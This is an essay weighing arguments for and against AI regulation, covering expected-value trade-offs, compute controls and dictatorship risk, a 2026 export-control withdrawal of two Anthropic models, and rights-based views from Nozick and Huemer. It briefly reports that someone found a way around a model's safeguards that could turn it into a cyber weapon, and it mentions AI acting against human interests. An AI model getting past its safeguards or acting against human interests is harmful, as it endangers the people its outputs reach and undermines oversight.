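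In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments are poor guardians even if AI is as dangerous as the pessimists think. He points out that an elected official bears little of the harm from extinction, because nearly all of it falls on foreigners or on people living after her term ends. He thinks governments neglect climate change and public debt for the same reason. They also want AI for war, policing and propaganda. So he expects governments to restrain companies while racing each other to build the most dangerous systems, as they did with nuclear technology when they built enough weapons to threaten civilization and let nuclear power stagnate.

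Organized groups would shape whatever rules remained. Tabarrok notes that senators at a 2023 hearing on AI asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. One senator quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman on the threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman may have meant jobs.

Even a successful campaign can backfire. Tabarrok's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a law environmentalists won around 1970 that makes American federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. By his account, oil and gas projects now have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, so the law obstructs clean energy.

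A commenter asked why anyone should instead trust companies, which care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that markets make owners care about the future. A farmer about to retire won't ruin her soil, because she would get less for the farm. This works when there is a buyer who can see the damage. It doesn't work for human extinction, and Ball's bankrupt company shows that it works badly for much smaller disasters.

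Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often fails, but think that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) He compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He said he had himself described the most likely outcome as regulatory capture, in which an industry takes control of its regulator. He therefore favors rules that he thinks are harder to capture, which would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the goals the companies intended.

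Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was not persuaded. He quoted advice that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case drastic action could itself do damage. He thought the rules the most pessimistic people want had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism.

Suppose a strict law would remove a quarter of the risk from AI but carry a 5% chance of producing a tyranny about as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 80% should accept the law, because she expects it to remove 20 percentage points of risk, while someone who puts the risk at 10% should reject it, because he expects it to remove only 2.5. Both worry about AI and agree on the chance of tyranny, but Ngo is right that they are no longer natural allies.

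Matthew Barnett, who also joined the discussion, proposed that a one-year pause should have to lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7% of people die in a normal year and AI might have saved them. Kokotajlo accepted that figure for people who care mainly about those now alive, and expected a well-timed one-year pause to lower the risk by at least ten points. Barnett was open to a pause but doubted that it would help much. He put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he could hardly expect a ten-point reduction. The supporter and the skeptic therefore apply the same threshold and differ only in their forecasts.

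### When success leads to dictatorship

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the pseudonymous writer thedavidsj argues that delaying AI has risks of its own. Strict control of the world's compute would give great power to whoever ran it, and they might use that power to make their rule permanent. He thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent, especially while democracy is in decline.

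Supporters of AI regulation often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already control. thedavidsj says the comparison fails because inspectors can guard uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates. AI chips do many kinds of work, and he doesn't believe anyone can detect the dangerous kinds without monitoring the rest. His view carries some weight because he advised the US government on chip export controls and spent months looking for a way to avoid this.

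Defenders of chip controls answer that training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could track while leaving home computers alone. That seems right for now. Tracking gets harder as ordinary chips improve, because inspectors would have to either watch more machines or leave more training unmonitored.

Some libertarians who worry about AI use an example that shows how control could defeat its own purpose. Without regulation, powerful AI arrives in 10 years. There is a 90% chance that nobody has solved alignment and everyone dies, and a 10% chance of a good future. With regulation, AI arrives in 20 years and the chance of solving alignment doubles to 20%. But if someone does solve it, there is a 75% chance that the result is a dictatorship. The chance of a good future is then only

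20% × 25% = 5%.

Regulation has made the technical problem easier but halved the chance of a good future. The other 15 percentage points are the chance of dictatorship, so the verdict also depends on how bad dictatorship would be. Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future 100.

| Value of a dictatorship | Expected value without regulation | Expected value with regulation | Highest chance of dictatorship worth accepting |
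|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 12.5 | 100% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| −100 | 10 | −10 | 25% |

The last column gives the chance of dictatorship, once alignment is solved, at which regulation stops being worthwhile. If life under a dictatorship would be at least half as good as a good future, regulation is worthwhile however likely dictatorship is. thedavidsj thinks such a dictatorship could be worse than no future, because it could include vast suffering, and on that view even a 30% chance would be too high.

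The example also assumes that an unregulated success never ends in dictatorship, though whoever first builds a powerful and obedient AI might use it to seize power. If that happened in 60% of unregulated successes, the chance of a good future without regulation would be 4%, and regulation would become the better choice. Wei Dai, who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely and wants more time to prevent it.

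Milder rules fare much better. If a reporting duty raised the chance of solving alignment only from 10% to 11%, and led to dictatorship in 1% of successes, the chance of a good future would rise to 10.9%. thedavidsj accepts some export controls, and rules that make sellers check who their customers are. His objection to severe control of compute gives no reason to reject the reporting rules that Kokotajlo wants.

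### Two models withdrawn

Until June 2026, most arguments about how American officials would use power over AI models were speculative. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. He calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

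The two sides disagree about why it happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

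The legal basis was weak as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that answering a question from a user abroad counts as an export, because the user never receives the model itself.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The law firm Steptoe reports that about 20 organizations got access, and that the list was neither public nor open to applications. The government approved a broad launch in early July.

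Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that companies recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. If that period lasts three months, the eighteen days Anthropic lost were a fifth of it.

### What the withdrawal shows about discretion

Outsiders can't tell whether the government acted from real fear or from spite. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had tried to label a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Even Ball, who knows the administration, couldn't decide whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. A published standard would have let people check, but Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be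 Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are", and he included the administration in that.

Officials who act without a standard can also favor their friends. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the latest models to his own party before an election and withholds them from the other. It has no evidence that this has happened. But the rules that were supposed to govern such access were still secret in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so voters might never find out if it did.

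All this should raise most people's estimate of *A*, though one order from one administration can't show how often such things will happen. It is also a reason not to rely on the absence of AI laws for protection. Congress had given nobody the power to license AI models, but officials used a 2018 export law instead. Ball had predicted something like this. Just Security, a legal website, had argued that the courts would immediately block any licensing scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. One company sued on 23 June, but Commerce, not a court, ended the restrictions.

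Many critics of the order want a statute in its place. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards, and the Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional power to overrule the president. Such safeguards should lower *A*. But a good statute could make a bad order last longer, because a company would find it harder to challenge an official with clear legal authority.

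Market-friendly critics disliked the order just as much. Cowen, who sits on an advisory board at Anthropic, warned that such moves could cripple AI progress. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Thierer, who blamed Anthropic for "inviting far-reaching controls" but still called the order a serious escalation. His position is consistent, since he opposed such powers before knowing who would use them. Supporters of licensing should ask whether they would want an administration they distrust to have that power.

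### Opposition depends on forecasts too

"Governments will misuse this power" and "AI will escape our control" are both predictions. Anyone who opposes an AI law because of its results should be able to say what evidence would change her mind.

In the break-even example, an opponent who expects misuse to do 9 units of harm rejects the law by a margin of half a unit. If better safeguards lowered her estimate to 8, she should support it. Her position is more fragile than that of a supporter who expects 0.5 units of harm, because a much smaller change in her estimate would reverse it.

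Some opponents say what would change their minds. In *Rules for Robots*, a report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel says policymakers should prioritize existential risks once someone shows that the danger is large enough. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute favors "light-touch regulation" over heavy-handed rules.

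Tabarrok's predictions have also had mixed results. He wrote in 2024 that no government would seriously consider rules against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on its own against human interests. Two years later, two members of Congress introduced a bill against misaligned AI, and the White House got companies to promise that their models wouldn't break into other systems. He was only partly wrong, since the bill has not passed and nobody can enforce the promise. His prediction about military priorities has been more accurate. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration's feud with Anthropic began when the company insisted on safeguards for military use of its models.

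### Does the record of ordinary regulation carry over?

Opponents of compulsory AI oversight have one clear advantage, because economists have studied regulation for decades and there is no record of superintelligent AI to study. But some of the evidence on regulation applies to AI better than the rest.

The finding that rules slow companies down probably applies to AI too, and libertarians who want delay depend on it. But rules may not slow governments. If officials exempted military AI, as Tabarrok expects, the most dangerous work could continue in secret while hospitals waited for better software. A libertarian who wants delay therefore needs a law that also binds the state, which is much harder to pass and enforce.

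The finding that lobbyists capture regulators should apply to AI regulation too, because a few rich companies have a great deal at stake. They would probably seek exemptions for themselves and burdens for smaller rivals. This is a stronger objection to complicated licensing than to a short rule requiring everyone to publish the same facts.

The record is much less informative about catastrophes. Most regulations concern harms that happen often enough to count, so economists can compare accidents before and after a rule. A rule that prevented a single enormous disaster would leave no such evidence. The record also cannot show how likely AI controls are to produce a permanent dictatorship. Environmental reviews have delayed many bridges, but they have not led to dictatorships. Like people who fear extinction, thedavidsj needs a forecast about something new, which counting past cases cannot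 settle.

### Who has to prove what

Broughel would require people who want regulation to show that a problem exists and that their remedy works before the government acts. He calls regulating without this proof "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase he takes from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

This demand is sensible for most rules. When a harm is small and reversible, the government can wait for evidence and correct its mistakes. But nobody can show in advance, to the standard of an ordinary drug trial, that a new kind of AI will cause a catastrophe. If Broughel's rule required such proof, it would forbid every precaution against a first disaster.

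The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the testing example, releasing a dangerous model caused a loss of 100 and holding back any model caused a loss of 20, so the regulator should hold a model back once the chance of danger exceeds 20%. If the law required her to prove that danger was more likely than not, she would have to release a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss would be 40, compared with 20 for holding it back.

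Some people argue that a person may bet her own money on a guess about the future, but that a government should be surer before it imposes a guess on millions. The principle is attractive, but it also applies to AI companies. A company that releases a model able to disable power grids imposes its guess on millions of people, most of whom aren't its customers. A moral presumption against coercion might still favor the company, but if the burden of proof is based on results, part of it falls on whoever creates a risk that others can't refuse or reverse.

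In June the government had to prove very little. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. A better law could let officials suspend a model for a few days on modest evidence, since waiting might be dangerous. It could then require them to publish their reasons and persuade a court to extend the suspension. Anyone who proposes to control the world's chips for decades should have to prove far more, including that the people in charge could be made to give the power back.

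## Whether an argument from rights avoids dependence on forecasts

Predictions about AI and about officials are both hard to prove, which makes it appealing to argue about AI laws from rights instead. A supporter of regulation can say that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, while an opponent can say that nobody may use force to stop peaceful people from working. If either principle held regardless of the results, a new forecast would give its defender no reason to change her mind.

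### A right not to be put in danger

Martin Smith's *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. The man has done no harm, but he still seems to have violated the stranger's rights. Many philosophers therefore accept a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed.

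On this view, a company that trains a model with a serious chance of killing everyone wrongs billions of people even if no disaster follows, and large expected benefits don't excuse it. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and she gets the benefit herself. But when a company endangers a farmer in Peru to make other people richer, the farmer doesn't get the benefit. Jones's model can't show this because it has only a single representative person.

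*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* makes a legal version of the argument. It starts from the right to life, because a person needs to be alive to enjoy any other right, and argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI. But it also cites a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. If regulation delays an AI that would have cured a patient, that patient could appeal to the same right. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save her, which favors the people a developer endangers, but we still need a forecast to estimate how many people are on each side.

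### Nozick on risky acts

Nearly everything people do puts someone at risk, so a right against all risk would forbid nearly everything. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick looks for a less strict rule. He describes a person's rights as a boundary around her. If an act might cross that boundary, society could ban it, allow it if the actor compensates anyone he actually harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk.

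Banning every act that might harm someone is too strict, but it is hard to say which risky acts to allow. One could forbid any act whose expected harm exceeds a certain amount. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If imposing an expected loss of a penny also violated someone's rights, then so would a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them, if a life is valued at $10 million. A year of careful driving would then probably violate the rights of everyone on the driver's street.

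Allowing any action as long as victims are compensated is too lax. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to run a pipe across a field, and the farmer would accept anything above $100. If they bargain, he might get $600, but if the company may dig first and pay for the damage later, he gets $100 and the company keeps the whole gain. Compensation also doesn't prevent fear. Someone may think her neighbor lucky if he slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000, but she would be afraid all month if a stranger told her he might break her arm and would pay her $2,000 if he did. Other people would be afraid too, and those he never attacked would get no compensation.

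Finally, nobody can compensate the dead. Nozick suggests a partial remedy, in which a person sells a company the right to collect whatever her killer would owe her estate, for money she receives while alive. This fails for extinction, because everyone at the company would die too. Ball's point about firms that can't pay for the damage they do applies even to disasters much smaller than extinction.

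Nozick also discusses an idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. For example, each driver endangers the others but gains the freedom to drive. Frontier AI doesn't fit this bargain well, because a handful of companies create the risk and almost everyone else only bears it.

If training a model carries a serious risk of extinction, Nozick's reasoning supports a ban. He then asks what society owes the people it stops. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might never have hit anyone. In a society that depends on cars, banning her from driving seriously disadvantages her, and the people who are safer as a result should compensate her, perhaps by paying for her taxis. But they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous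 process but can still make money in other ways.

An AI company looks more like the manufacturer than the driver. It can still sell the models it has, so the public wouldn't owe it the profits it hoped to make from the next one. A small firm with no other way to earn a living would have a better claim to compensation. Much depends on how one describes the activity, as Nozick admits, because training a frontier model is unusual but can also be described as running a business, which is common.

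An argument from rights still depends on forecasts at two points. People will pay for a ban only if it makes them enough safer, and Nozick thinks that a ban they won't pay for should not go ahead. They also have to decide which risks are serious enough to ban. Nozick suggests that the probability threshold might be lower for worse harms, which would make it very low for extinction, but he doubts that a theory of natural rights can determine it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson also argued for a threshold, according to an account of the debate from Stockholm University. Wherever the threshold is, someone has to estimate whether the risk from a training run exceeds it.

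Smith tries to solve the puzzles by rethinking risk, distinguishing how probable an outcome is from how abnormal it would be. When a man spins a revolver's cylinder, the loaded chamber is unlikely to come up, but nothing abnormal has to happen for it to do so. A supporter of AI regulation could use this idea to avoid giving a percentage chance of disaster. She would still have to say whether disaster would be a normal result of building the systems she wants regulated, and AI researchers disagree about that too.

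Libertarians who accept all this may still object to the state enforcing a ban. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's case for even a minimal state fails at every step. Anyone he persuades needs another account of who may enforce the ban.

### Paying for the risk in advance

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, proposes that AI companies pay people in advance for the risk of extinction, since they couldn't compensate anyone afterward. A strict libertarian could bill airlines a little for the small danger their flights pose to people in the houses below. An AI developer would likewise owe something to everyone it endangers. If it can't pay, Soares regards the risk it takes with their lives as a kind of theft. He doubts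 that anyone could set up such a scheme, and supports a shutdown enforced by governments as a last resort.

One commenter worked out a price. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or roughly $2,000 trillion, and spread the bill over 77 years:

0.38% × $2,000 trillion / 77 ≈ $99 billion a year.

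The table repeats the calculation with other forecasts and divides the bill among 8 billion people.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Yearly bill | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.038% | $10 billion | $1.20 |
| 0.38% | $99 billion | $12 |
| 5% | $1.3 trillion | $162 |

A large company might be able to pay the first bill, but the last would probably stop the industry. The commenter also notes that a estimate based on 20 years of output leaves out the value of human life. American regulators value a life at $10 million, which makes a 0.38% chance of death worth $38,000 per person, or about $490 a year.

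Another commenter objects that a government would punish companies for harm it merely expects, and that officials could abuse their discretion over the estimates. In response to criticism of the details, Soares says he was making a theoretical point, not offering a finished policy.

The scheme could avoid official estimates by letting each person name her own price. But people would base their prices on their own forecasts, and some would refuse any price. One commenter said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that no sum would be enough if he already had $50 million. If the company needed everyone's consent, one refusal could stop it.

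Others have suggested charges that would be easier to calculate than a payment to every living person. Trout (2024) would make developers pay the government a fee for each training run above a threshold, based on effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* would have developers issue catastrophe bonds and pay investors more if independent assessors rated their safety practices badly. But somebody still has to estimate how much danger a given amount of compute or a bad rating represents, and if that estimate is wrong, the charge will be too.

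### Huemer's presumption against coercion

Huemer starts from the ordinary belief that it is normally wrong to attack peaceful people or take their property, and applies it to governments too. In Cato Unbound's *Plausible Libertarianism* (2013), Caplan quotes Huemer's example of a sinking lifeboat whose passengers refuse to bail out the water until one man forces them to at gunpoint. Huemer thinks this is justified if the man has good reason to expect benefits that are very large and much larger than the harms. He does not think the man may also force them to pray to Poseidon or give $50 to his friend Sally.

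By the same reasoning, a government that faced a real danger from AI could force companies to do only what a sound plan required. An official who approved a model only after its maker dropped an unrelated lawsuit would exceed that limit, just as collecting Sally's $50 does.

Huemer doesn't say exactly how much larger the benefits must be. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, he requires them to be at least many times greater than the costs. If nobody knows the costs or benefits but they could plausibly be of similar size, the presumption wins and the government should leave people alone. Let *k* be the factor by which benefits must exceed costs. In the terms of the break-even formula, a law then has to satisfy

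*p*·*e*·*L* > *k*(*C* + *A*),

so the break-even probability becomes

*p*\* = *k*(*C* + *A*) / (*e*·*L*).

A consequentialist sets *k* to 1. The table applies larger values of *k* to two laws from the earlier examples. The first removes a fifth of the risk at a total cost of 2, and the second, a disclosure law, removes a fiftieth at a cost of 0.06.

| *k* | Break-even probability, stronger law | Break-even probability, disclosure law |
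|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |
| 50 | 50% | 15% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% and uses a *k* of 10 should reject the stronger law and accept the disclosure law. If new evidence raised her estimate to 12%, she should accept both. Her presumption makes her harder to persuade, but she still has to change her mind when the forecast changes enough. She would need a *k* above 100 to reject the stronger law even when catastrophe was certain.

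The same *k* need not apply to every law. Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, suggests that more serious rights violations require more to justify them. A duty to publish a report would then need a smaller *k* than a law that sent researchers to prison. He also compares the benefits with the harm to the people whose rights the law violates, not with every cost. If the stronger law's cost of 2 consisted of 0.5 in such harm and 1.5 in other costs, a *k* of 10 would require benefits of 10 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 6.5, and the break-even probability would be 3.25% instead of 10%.

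Caplan likes Huemer's approach partly because libertarians then only have to show that the results of freedom are tolerable, not that they are the best possible. This is an advantage in an argument about price controls. But human extinction is not tolerable, so a libertarian who wants to leave AI unregulated has to argue that extinction is unlikely enough.

### Does the developer have a right to continue?

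Huemer's presumption protects people who are minding their own business, which may not include a developer who endangers everyone. Huemer says nobody has a right to impose excessive risks on others, even by accident. He thinks gun ownership passes this test because gun accidents kill only about 0.3 in every 100,000 Americans a year. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is equivalent to about 100 deaths per 100,000 a year, more than 300 times as many. If the chance of extinction over the same period were 0.003%, the two risks would be about equal.

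So a developer's claim to be left alone also depends on the forecast. If her work imposes an excessive risk, she has no right to continue, and the government can justify stopping her even if the benefits aren't many times greater than the costs. If her work is about as dangerous as owning a gun, the government needs benefits that large to justify stopping her.

Huemer adds that the law doesn't normally ban things that only make a crime easier, if someone still has to decide to commit it. This gives more protection to a developer whose model might help a hacker attack a hospital than to one whose model might attack the hospital unprompted. On Huemer's principles, then, rules against misuse are harder to justify than rules against loss of control, which is the reverse of Ball's ranking.

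### Catastrophes and the burden of proof

Rights may also give way when enough is at stake. Huemer considers a sheriff who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. He thinks the sheriff must not frame the man to stop a riot, but should if doing so would somehow prevent World War III. Nozick is less clear. Freiman and Kuznicki argued over his exception for "catastrophic moral horror", which comes from a footnote where Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid deciding whether rights are absolute.

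Extinction would surely count as such a horror, but a legislator faces only a chance of it. An exception that required certainty would never apply in time. Yet rights would protect nobody if any chance at all could override them, since someone can always imagine how a student's use of a laptop might lead to extinction. Caplan asks whether it would be wrong to steal a dime from everyone on Earth to save the world. The thief would take about $800 million, and few people would object if the plan was sure to work. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, most would call it ordinary theft.

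Rights make a difference when the evidence is poor. Suppose credible estimates of the danger from a new model run from 0.1% to 10%, and everyone agrees that a risk above 1% is too high to impose without consent. If the public's right to safety comes first, the developer has to show that the risk is below 1%. She can't, so she has to wait. If her right to be left alone comes first, the government has to show that the risk is high enough to justify force. It can't, so she may go ahead. Two people with the same evidence would therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about who has to prove what. But if researchers established that the risk was 0.001%, or that it was 40%, the two would probably agree.

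In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) proposes principles that take account of the rights of both the people exposed to a risk and those who impose it. This seems fairer than ignoring either group, but it requires an estimate of how large the risk is.

### The price of an absolute rule

An argument from rights can avoid depending on forecasts if its principle is absolute. An absolute ban on imposing risk would stop every AI developer, because nobody can show that the danger is exactly zero. It would also stop the regulator, since any AI law might put an innocent person in prison or delay a cure. The same ban would forbid people from driving, or from visiting a friend when they might be carrying an infection.

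Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute principles have no good way of handling uncertainty. They forbid almost everything if they apply to any chance of wrongdoing, and almost nothing if they apply only when wrongdoing is certain. A threshold in between leads to odd results. For example, if an absolute rule forbids imposing more than a 1% chance of extinction and each training run carries a 0.6% chance, the rule permits each of two runs but forbids the pair, which carries a 1.2% chance. If ten companies each do one run, every company obeys the rule, but the combined chance of extinction is 5.8%. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) disputes Huemer's conclusion and argues that absolute priorities can guide risky choices satisfactorily. Even so, a rule with a threshold still depends on forecasts, because someone has to estimate the risk of each run.

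A commenter on Econlib offers strict libertarians a softer position, which he credits to the economist Walter Block. Under libertarian theory, someone who takes a man's gun without permission to stop a massacre only owes him compensation afterwards. A government could likewise stop a company's work and pay for its losses. But to decide whether a pause was worth the compensation, an official would need to know how dangerous the work was.

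An absolute ban on coercion avoids dependence on forecasts only if it also rules out force against people who merely endanger others. Otherwise its defender has to judge who is dangerous enough to stop. If she accepts the broader ban, she has to oppose every compulsory AI law, even if she is certain that the next model would kill everyone by accident. She also can't use force to stop the man with the revolver before the gun goes off.
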